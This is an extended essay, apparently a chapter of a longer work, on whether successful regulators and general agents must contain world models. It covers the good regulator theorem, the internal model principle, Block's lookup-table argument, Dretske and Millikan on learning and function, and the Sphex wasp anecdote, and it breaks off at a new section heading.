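A regulator that always does nothing leaves the temperature at 10°, 20° and 30° equally often, an entropy of about 1.58 bits. One that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and opens the vents on hot days always keeps it at 20°, so the entropy is zero. A third regulator might choose randomly between vents and blinds on hot days and do just as well, but Conant and Ashby would call it unnecessarily complex.

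Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state of the system, so a function h from S to R describes its behavior. To prove it, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore uses two actions in the same state only if they have the same outcome, and it can drop one of them without raising the entropy.

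"Model" here means only the function h, which can be very simple. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that h can even be constant. If insulation kept the greenhouse at 20° in all weather, a regulator that always did nothing would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copied its input to its output could also count as a model.

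Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A reader's comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes streets that tend to fill with rubbish and a regulator whose attempts to clean them only sometimes succeed. Doing nothing makes the outcome most predictable, so it is optimal under the theorem's definition. Another reader replied that "good" in the theorem just means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair account of the original paper's definition, but the proof still supports much less than the title suggests. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

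### When a memory has to be a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a delay between observing and acting. The regulator first receives data X about the system and stores some information, M. Later it receives further data Y, which determine its task, and must act using only M and Y. To save memory, M should be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

Suppose a controller watches the evening sky and decides at night whether to cover a crop. A red sky and a still evening each mean an 80% chance of frost, haze means 50%, and cloud means 20%. If the crop is worth covering whenever the chance is above 30%, the controller only has to remember "cover" or "don't cover".

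Now suppose the crop might instead be a hardier one, worth covering only when the chance of frost is above 60%, and the controller finds out only at night which crop it is. It then needs three possible memory states, one for each chance of frost (80%, 50% and 20%). It still has no reason to remember whether the sky was red or the evening was calm, because both mean the same chance of frost.

Wentworth proved more generally that if the possible tasks are varied enough, M must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given X. Tasks are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task calls for different actions. In the example, the 30% crop calls for different actions at probabilities of 20% and 50%, and the 60% crop calls for different actions at 50% and 80%.

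This is a much better sense of "model", because the memory contains only the controller's information about the world. However, it applies only to a controller that makes the best possible decisions, has to conserve memory, and isn't given its task in advance. It doesn't apply to a machine built to draw one smiley face, because that machine's task is fixed. Wentworth also left open what happens when a regulator with imperfect knowledge tries to minimize entropy, a case that *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has since covered.

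### Cancelling a constant disturbance

In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the *internal model principle*. It applies to feedback controllers that completely remove the effect of a lasting disturbance, even when the designer's figures for the system are slightly wrong. They proved that, for linear systems, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

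Suppose a constant draught makes a room 4 degrees colder than its target. At each step, a controller supplies enough heat to make up half of the latest shortfall. The shortfall goes from 4 degrees to 2, then 3, then 2.5, and settles at about 2.7. If the controller made up a share k of the shortfall instead of half, the shortfall would settle at 4/(1 + k). But if k were 1 or more, the temperature would keep swinging, so the shortfall can only settle above 2 degrees.

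A different controller adds half of the latest shortfall to the heat it is already supplying. Its heat rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5 degrees, approaching 4, while the shortfall falls from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5, approaching zero. The stored heat is the internal model, because it stays constant once there is no shortfall, just as the draught does. If the draught became a degree colder at every step, the controller would stay 2 degrees behind, and it would need a second store that tracked the rate of change to close the gap. To cancel a disturbance that rose and fell in a regular wave, it would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

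A designer who knew about the draught could build in 4 extra degrees of heat. The principle doesn't cover this, because the design would fail if the draught turned out to lower the temperature by 3 degrees instead.

The controller with the store also learns, by the definition used here. When a room is exactly on target, the controller supplies 4 degrees of heat if it has been exposed to a draught there and none if it hasn't. But it learns only one number, because the designer built in the assumption that the draught is constant.

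### Watt's governor

James Watt's steam governor, from 1788, seems to control an engine without any model. Two heavy balls hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) to question whether thinking has to work by manipulating representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. The governor has no such sequence of steps. Van Gelder also argued that the angle of its arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because the two match only when the engine is running steadily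 and because each continuously affects the other. He thought equations for how they change together explain the governor better than talk of representation.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the speed, because their angle carries information about it that the valve linkage uses to adjust the steam. The equations describe how the angle and the speed affect each other, but Bechtel's account also explains why an engineer would put the arms there.

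Bechtel's reply seems right. A lag doesn't rule out representation, since a thermometer that takes a minute to catch up with the air still represents its temperature. But the representation he found in the governor is much less than a model that could predict what the engine would do under a different valve setting. The internal model principle doesn't require the governor to have more, because the governor doesn't remove errors completely. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve opens further only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load, like the room that stays 2.7 degrees too cold.

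### Beliefs for a thermostat and a doorstop

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define "model" so that every successful regulator has one, though sometimes a trivial one. They assume that an agent and its environment change in steps, without randomness. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

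In a simple example, a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The system cycles through four combinations of heating and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

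These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, heated it for one step and then read 21 would conclude that it was at 21, which fits the belief attached to "off". The definition allows forgetting, so the new belief can be vaguer than the evidence, but it can't rule out anything consistent with the evidence.

Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way, with every belief implying that its goal is satisfied. The result holds even when the agent can't see the whole environment, and the goal can concern either the environment or the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature. The result also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer must therefore always attribute the same belief to it, whereas a detective's beliefs change with new clues.

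The observer has to choose the boundary and the goal, as with judgments of agency. The observer also chooses which beliefs to attribute, but can choose only beliefs that fit how the system actually changes. Even so, the theorem is no reason to treat a doorstop's model as knowledge. If the theorem were applied to a version of Watt's governor that moves in steps, both philosophers could keep most of their claims. An observer can attribute a model to the governor, but still has to ask how much the model explains.

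### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to show how much a machine could do without a model. In the mid-1980s, he began building robots from layers of simple reactions. The lowest layer of an early robot called Allen kept it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places. Each new layer could override the ones below it, which otherwise kept running as before.

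A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the part that steered Herbert to the can. The hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at it again whenever it needs to.

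Herbert shows that fixed reactions can produce a useful sequence of actions in a cluttered building, but it had only one job. Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's group, wanted a robot called Toto to go to whichever landmark a person chose. Toto was also made from simple layers, but as it explored, it had to record the landmarks and how they connected. We would expect this from Wentworth's theorem, since Toto had to store information before it knew where somebody would send it.

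### How an agent's choices reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The term "world model" has several meanings in AI, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things. Richens and colleagues mean a list of probabilities, one for each chance that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. They make four main assumptions:

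- The world has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The probabilities stay the same over time.
- The agent sees the complete state and makes no random choices.
- For every goal in a certain class, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The number δ is a form of regret. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and the goal's *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

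Suppose a worn switch starts a machine 30% of the time, and a researcher wants to work out this figure from an agent's choices. The researcher gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the switch ten times and can be achieved in either of two ways. The machine can start at most r times, or it can start more than r times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes.

The researcher repeats this for each value of r. When r is 2, the chance of more than two starts is 62%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". When r is 3, the chance of at most three starts is 65%, so it chooses "at most". This switch at r = 3 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent that only had to do half as well as a perfect agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4. Doing the same for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

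More presses give a better estimate. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each press. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The table gives this limit when P is 0.5.

| δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

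Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must therefore have accurate information about its environment, provided it can achieve this on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception because the error can be many times larger than a very small probability. The agent may know almost nothing about an event that happens once in a million steps.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the assumption about competence because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

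The theorem does not apply to agents with one-step goals. If one switch starts a machine 30% of the time and another 20%, an agent that wants the machine to start on the next step presses the first. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the very next step, its policy puts no limits on any of the probabilities. A thermostat that reacts only to the latest reading is closer to this kind of agent than to one that plans a hundred steps ahead.

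The theorem doesn't apply directly to Flint's controller either. Some Life arrangements have no earlier state, so nothing can lead to them, and the first assumption fails. The controller also sees only part of the grid and has a single goal.

### How much does such an agent understand?

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that make random choices and see only part of the world. Here δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most" and "more than" would always do at least half as well as possible, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two possible sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

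The extension applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it happens to have tried the right action in the right state often enough. It needs only the relevant probability and enough arithmetic to make the first choice, and never needs to know where it is or whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and that it fails if goals concern only what the agent can observe.

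Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, which they present as an answer to Brooks. Their theorem limits what a machine like Herbert could become without storing more information. But they say the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model to plan. The model could be spread across a vast table of reactions, one for each goal and situation. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that his robots need a central part that consults a map.

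### Agents that cope with changes in the world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep the same goal while the world changes. Their agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the world, such as a prediction or a diagnosis. It is told what has changed, and it must do well after any change that alters variables without depending on the values of other variables, including random mixtures of such changes.

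Suppose an agent earns a reward for correctly predicting rain. A barometer usually falls before rain, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain. To keep predicting well after someone pushes the needle, the agent has to ignore it, so we can infer from its policy that the barometer doesn't cause the rain.

An observer can work out the probability of an event by mixing in a change that forces the event and seeing when the best prediction switches. Suppose a change makes rain certain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 20%, the best prediction switches from "dry" to "rain" when q passes 37.5%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. An observer who sees the switch at 37.5% can therefore calculate the 20%.

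Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all tasks of this kind, the causal relations among all the variables that affect a perfect agent's reward can be worked out from its policies. If the agent has a small regret, the inferred relations contain errors that grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. The 2025 paper adds that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new worlds than with new goals. To plan for a new goal, it needs to know how likely each next state is, but not which part of that state caused another.

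### Having a model and having learned it

The theorems are about the information in a finished policy, wherever it came from, although both papers describe these agents as having "learned" their models. Richens and Everitt use "learned" to mean that somebody could use the policy to answer any question that a causal model of the world would answer. A designer who already knew the world could write such a policy by hand, and the agent would satisfy the theorem before it had observed anything.

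Conant and Ashby's paper has the same gap. They inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. But learning isn't part of their proof, and the greenhouse regulator could have had its three responses from the start. Virgo and colleagues' theorem also applies to a thermostat whose rule never changes.

Wentworth's theorem and the internal model principle come closer to requiring learning. The frost controller has to store something about each evening that changes what it does at night, but its designer may have built in the connection between the sky and frost. The heating controller has to find the size of the draught from its own errors, but its designer assumed that the draught would be constant.

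As in the ten-step game, learning helps when the designer doesn't know which world the agent will face. Suppose the switch starts the machine 30% of the time in one world and 70% of the time in another. With ten presses and r = 5, choosing "at most five" succeeds 95% of the time in the first world but only 15% in the second, so a fixed-rule controller can't choose well in both. An agent given 100 practice presses before the test could count the starts and almost always make the right choice in either world.

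## Is the right behaviour enough, whatever produces it?

Suppose one agent learns which buttons to press by practising a hundred times, while another is given the answer by its designer. In a later test, they press the same buttons and succeed equally often. Someone who judges intelligence only by behaviour has no reason to rank one above the other. Some critics of this approach say that it matters what goes on inside a system while it acts, and others that it matters how the system came to act that way.

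### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass any such test without being intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason, rather than cleverer than others.

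He began by making the opposing view as strong as he could. On this view, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Requiring only the capacity avoids some easy counterexamples. A prisoner who pretends to be stupid and a paralysed person who can't type both have the capacity, even if they never use it.

Block's machine works because two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second person's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds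 the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in the same way.

Block's machine could talk sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each grandmaster's moves to the other.

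The same method would work for a robot, as long as its sensors can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. The programmers could list every possible series of inputs and store a suitable movement for each. In principle, the argument also covers a controller in Life, which can receive only a finite number of signals before its deadline.

Block called his conclusion *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked on different principles. He claimed only that some kinds of processing are too simple to make behaviour intelligent, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly what kind of processing is needed.

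Block's objection is that the machine only matches strings. His remark about puns may suggest that he objects to the programmers' role, but he says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with nobody's wit stored in it. He also thought that people could build a machine with an intelligence of its own by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems.

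### How long could the table last?

Nobody could build this table. Block worked from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and guessed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. Even if the programmers saved space by storing only one reply to each remark, they would need about 10^750 replies for a conversation in which the judge made 50 remarks, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

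Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* challenges Searle's best-known example, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following rules in a book. To make the problem of size easier to see, Levesque instead imagines a person who can't add but has to give the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers.

One book that would work lists the answer to every possible problem. Each problem contains 200 digits, so the book needs 10^200 entries. Even with Levesque's generous estimate of 10^100 atoms in the universe, each atom would have to store 10^100 answers. Another book that would work is a pamphlet containing a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying. Solving a problem with the pamphlet takes about 600 lookups, instead of one in the first book.

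According to Levesque, someone who memorized the pamphlet would really be adding, whereas someone who used the giant book would only be looking up answers. Since the giant book can't exist, he argues that anything able to produce these sums must take the numbers apart and combine the results, which is what adding is. Conversation is much more complicated than addition, so he thinks it would be even harder to fake.

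Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a lookup table could keep up a conversation. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table must double in size. He assumed that space could store one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres wide, and rounded the capacity of the universe up to 10^200 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so a table that filled the universe would run out after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even a table of 10^1200 bits would run out in less than five minutes.

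Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) then allowed for the speed of light. By his revised figures, a table as big as the universe could hold 36.6 seconds of conversation, but most of its answers would take far too long to arrive. A smaller table can answer sooner but holds less, and the best compromise holds 26.9 seconds. A table one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold 5.6 seconds.

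A machine could avoid these limits if it stored replies only to the questions it was going to face. Shieber responds that a judge can choose questions at random and keep them secret, then use the replies to estimate what share of all possible conversations the machine can handle. If it could handle only half, the chance that it would reply sensibly in at least 75 out of 100 random conversations is below about 1 in 500, and for 750 out of 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A table that covered half of all conversations would still be half the size of the full table, which is too large to fit in the universe.

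People tend to ask about the same things, so real judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations. Block suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Such a machine might outlast the limit if the judge asked ordinary questions, though a judge trying to expose it could do so with unusual ones.

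In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson is more concerned with how fast the lookup table grows than with its size. The table proves that, for a test of any fixed length, some program could pass. A critic who accepts this could still object that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. But to show that no practical program could pass, the critic would have to claim that no program can pass with far fewer resources than the table, which is a very strong claim that nobody has proved. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) says that a lookup table shows only that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum.

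### Do these replies refute Block?

Block expected the objection that his machine would be too large to build. But he was attacking a view about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only had to be conceivable. Similarly, a definition of "bachelor" that included a married man would be wrong even if the man were fictional.

A defender could amend the definition to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially. Block says that Dennett pressed him on this at a conference in 1978. Block answered that the amended definition mentions how the machine works, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He added that human thinking might also need resources that grow exponentially, and might succeed only because our tasks are short enough.

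Shieber concedes that Block is "right in principle" and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a machine that passes long enough tests almost certainly isn't using a table, so behaviour can reveal the processing that Block cared about. This seems right. If a machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, we can rule out a table without opening the machine.

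Levesque presents his argument as support for Turing, but he too relies on a difference in processing. His two books would give the same sums, but he says only one of them amounts to adding. Levesque (2014) later wrote in *On Our Best Behaviour* that the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself, including how a system can achieve it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a more direct challenge. It accepts that the lookup machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. A behaviourist could then deny that the machine is intelligent without examining how it works. However, this reply works only if what the machine says is flawed in some way, and Block designed the machine so that it wouldn't be.

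Ruling out a table doesn't show that whatever replaces it is intelligent. The pamphlet for adding, for example, works like a pocket calculator. In Life, a table with a response to every random grid would not fit in Flint's corner, so a successful controller would need a more general method. But that method could be very simple, like the one used by Levine's machine, which overwrites each symbol it reaches. The replicator that tests building sites with sparks doesn't need a large table, but its processing is elementary. Block's reason for calling his own machine unintelligent would probably apply to it too.

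In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) questions what nearly everyone else accepts, that the lookup machine has no intelligence. He imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, including her beliefs and intentions. Because this program can go through only a finite number of states in an hour, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table of replies without programmers having to think of them. McDermott regards this as a form of optimization, in which a program does less work but gives the same results. He argues that if the original program has mental states, we should grant them to the table too.

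McDermott thinks people reject this because they picture a clerk who searches the table without understanding it. He points out that the clerk shouldn't be compared with a person. The chip that runs an intelligent program also carries out one trivial instruction after another, and nobody should judge the program's intelligence by the chip's.

But the system as a whole has changed too. When someone mentions the weather, the original program might have to recall Bertha's garden and work out whether rain would help. With the table, all of that happened before the conversation began, and the program only has to find the entry. If thinking has to happen during the conversation, the optimization removed it, though it is hard to say exactly when. A program that stored ten common replies and worked out the rest would still be thinking, and someone could go on adding stored replies one at a time.

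### Lovelace's objection and Turing's learning machines

Ada Lovelace raised an older complaint about where a machine's behaviour comes from. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that introduced his test. He said that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. His fuller answer was a plan for machines that learn. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass the test. He suggested that they instead write a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and teach it with rewards and punishments. The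 teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

This raises the puzzle of how a machine that follows rules can change them. Turing's solution was that learning changes only some of the rules and leaves the others fixed. Chollet's description of a learner has the same structure.

Turing's plan answers part of Lovelace's objection. The people who build a learner order it to learn, but they may not know what it will end up doing. Ashby did not choose which of the 390,625 settings his homeostat would stop at. But the learner's new behaviour also has to work better than its old behaviour, because even a machine that acted on coin tosses would do things nobody had ordered.

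### Ryle on habit and intelligent practice

Gilbert Ryle made learning part of his account of intelligence in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He said that each performance of a mere habit is a copy of the one before, whereas in an intelligent practice earlier performances change later ones, and the agent is still learning. Recruits pick up habits through drill, such as how to hold a rifle on parade, but acquire intelligent skills through training, which develops their own judgement. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind is not acting from habit, because he tests his footing and is ready for something to go wrong.

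A thermostat would have only habits by this standard. Yet Ryle opposed psychologism. As Block notes, he thought that judging whether a performance is intelligent means asking about capacities and skills rather than causes. Ryle distinguished habits from intelligent practices by what the agent does and would do.

This leaves his account open to the lookup machine, which can behave as if it were learning. Suppose the judge says that "blick" means "dog", and half an hour later asks whether a blick can bark. The machine prints "yes". It would have printed "no" if the judge had said that "blick" means "fish". The earlier message changed and improved the machine's later response, in a situation that the machine could not have identified at the start. The machine therefore meets the definition of learning used here, even though the programmers wrote both answers in advance.

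So the lookup machine is a problem both for people who demand learning and for those who demand only sensible behaviour. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to ask *how* it learns. One sign would be that the machine would have no entries left once the hour was up, while Aunt Bertha could still use the new word the next day.

### Dretske on what learning explains

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a different role. He asked how the meaning of an internal state can affect what a system does. When a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the meaning of the words is irrelevant, because the same sounds would shatter it if they meant something else. If brain states cause movements in this way, what they mean does not help to explain behaviour.

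Dretske's solution starts from *indication*. One thing indicates another if, under normal conditions, it occurs only when the other is present. Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a lever, but only while a tone is playing. A state in the rat's brain indicates the tone, and therefore that food is available. At first, this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. As the rat collects rewards, learning connects the state to pressing because the state indicates that food is available. The tone then triggers each press, but to explain why the brain state leads to pressing rather than some other movement, we have to mention what the state indicates.

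In Dretske's view, inborn behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. Natural selection favoured this reaction because the sound indicated bats to the moths' ancestors. But an individual moth has the reaction because of its genes, and would have it even if it had grown up where the sound indicated nothing. Similarly, a school's policy of admitting only children who can read explains why all its pupils can read, but not why any particular child can. Dretske's argument would also apply to a wasp's instincts.

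A thermostat raises a similar problem. An engineer connects a metal strip to the heating because how the strip bends indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates explains the connection only because the engineer knew about it, not because the thermostat discovered it.

Dennett objected to this special treatment of learning in "Do-It-Yourself Understanding". He argued that evolution or a designer can make the same kind of connection that learning does. Natural selection kept the moth's reaction because of what the sound indicated, just as rewards strengthened the rat's. An engineer can build in such a connection on purpose. Dennett saw no reason why an individual should have to make its own connections for their meaning to count.

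He had earlier illustrated how use can settle meaning with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Somebody moves the machine to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin of the same size. The first time it does so, it makes an error by its original standard. But if its new owners keep it because it accepts the local coin, the same internal state now counts as correct, even though the mechanism hasn't changed and the machine has learned nothing.

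Dretske could reply that learned reactions can be unlearned, while inborn ones can't. The rat will eventually stop pressing if the tone no longer predicts food, but the moth will go on diving even if the sound no longer predicts bats. This difference is important for a controller, but it depends on whether the connection can still change, not on where it came from. A rat that learned the connection and was then given a drug that blocked further learning would also go on pressing after the tone stopped predicting food.

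### Millikan on function

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan gave a more general account of how history matters. She defined a thing's *proper function* as, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them came to exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. A thing can have a function it never performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, even though most sperm never do.

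Proper functions can also come from learning. If natural selection favoured a mechanism because it produced useful new habits, a habit it produces today also has a function, even if no ancestor had that habit. Millikan can therefore agree with Dennett that moths have states with a purpose, and with Dretske that a state's past matters as well as its present effects.

One consequence of Millikan's theory is hard to accept. She held that if molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a person, the double would have no proper functions, and therefore no beliefs or intentions, however normally it behaved.

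### Two identical controllers

The heating controller that corrects half of its latest error at each step is a simple test case. After long enough in its draughty room, it has learned from its errors to supply 4 degrees of heat. An engineer then builds an exact physical copy, including the stored 4. The copy has never heated a room, so it did not learn this number from errors of its own.

If the engineer puts each controller in a room with the same draught, both rooms will be on target from the first step. If the draught is only 3 degrees, both rooms will be 1 degree too warm, then half a degree, then a quarter. If the engineer locks the stored number first, both rooms will stay 1 degree too warm. No test from this point on could reveal which controller had the training.

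Block's principle treats the original and the copy alike because they process information in the same way, and it would do so even if the copy had come together by accident. Ryle's standard also treats them alike if it concerns what they would do next. Both would keep adjusting to their mistakes if the store were unlocked, and both would have only a habit if it were locked.

Dretske's account distinguishes the trained controller from its copy. The trained controller supplies 4 degrees because its past errors indicated a draught of that size, while the copy does so because an engineer set it that way. If the copy moves to the room with the 3-degree draught, it can adjust in a few steps without any change to its design. Its new number then comes from its own errors, and the difference disappears.

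Dennett would not think the copied controller lacked anything important, since the engineer copied a number that worked. Under Millikan's account, the copy also has a function, because the engineer made it as a result of the original's success. Only a controller that came together by accident would have no function. It would heat the room just as well, but if it broke, nobody could say it had failed at its purpose.

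By the definition used here, the trained controller has learned and the copy has not, because learning requires a change that earlier observations caused. But they are equally able to learn, and this ability determines how they will cope with an unfamiliar room. Chollet's measure can also distinguish them only if the evaluator counts what happened before the copy existed. If the evaluation starts afterwards, the stored 4 is prior knowledge for both.

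In Flint's control question, every controller starts out like the copy, with no experience of its own. This would be true even if the designer had spent years training the controller on simulated grids before writing its final state into the corner, and it would be true of an exact model of a human brain. If intelligence required a past, nothing in the corner could be intelligent at the start, whatever it could do later. Kosoy's criterion doesn't have this consequence, because it depends only on what the controller learns or detects after the run begins.

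## What do simple organisms and simple programs show?

Animals also begin life with responses they did not have to learn. Philosophers often use a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* to show how mindless such responses can be. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes inside as if to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

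Dennett used the story for about thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

### The wasps that changed their behaviour

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre played the trick forty times on one wasp, but he also wrote that wasps of the same species in another colony learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, described Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that stopped repeating herself. Wooldridge left out the American wasp, and later writers relied on his account.

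The table gives the main results that Keijzer collected.

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty repetitions by one wasp; only a few in another colony |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp stopped after four, four and seven removals on three different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then the wasp pulled the prey in |
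| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repetitions at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 broke out |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also serve a purpose. Some wasps use the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to face her prey. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest when the wasp pulls it in backwards.

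But a wasp that breaks out of the loop hasn't necessarily learned. If every wasp skipped the inspection at random about 4% of the time, roughly 55% would repeat it in all 15 trials, which matches Brockmann's 12 out of 22. The Peckhams' wasp also didn't improve from day to day. She needed more removals on the last day than on the first.

Other behaviour gives better evidence that the wasps have memory. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and inspects each before bringing more caterpillars. Baerends and his future wife replaced a burrow with a plaster nest so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. What the wasp found during an inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and the next. This is identification on the ladder described earlier, because the wasp finds out which of several conditions a nest is in and acts on that information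 hours later.

### A bacterium that compares now with a moment ago

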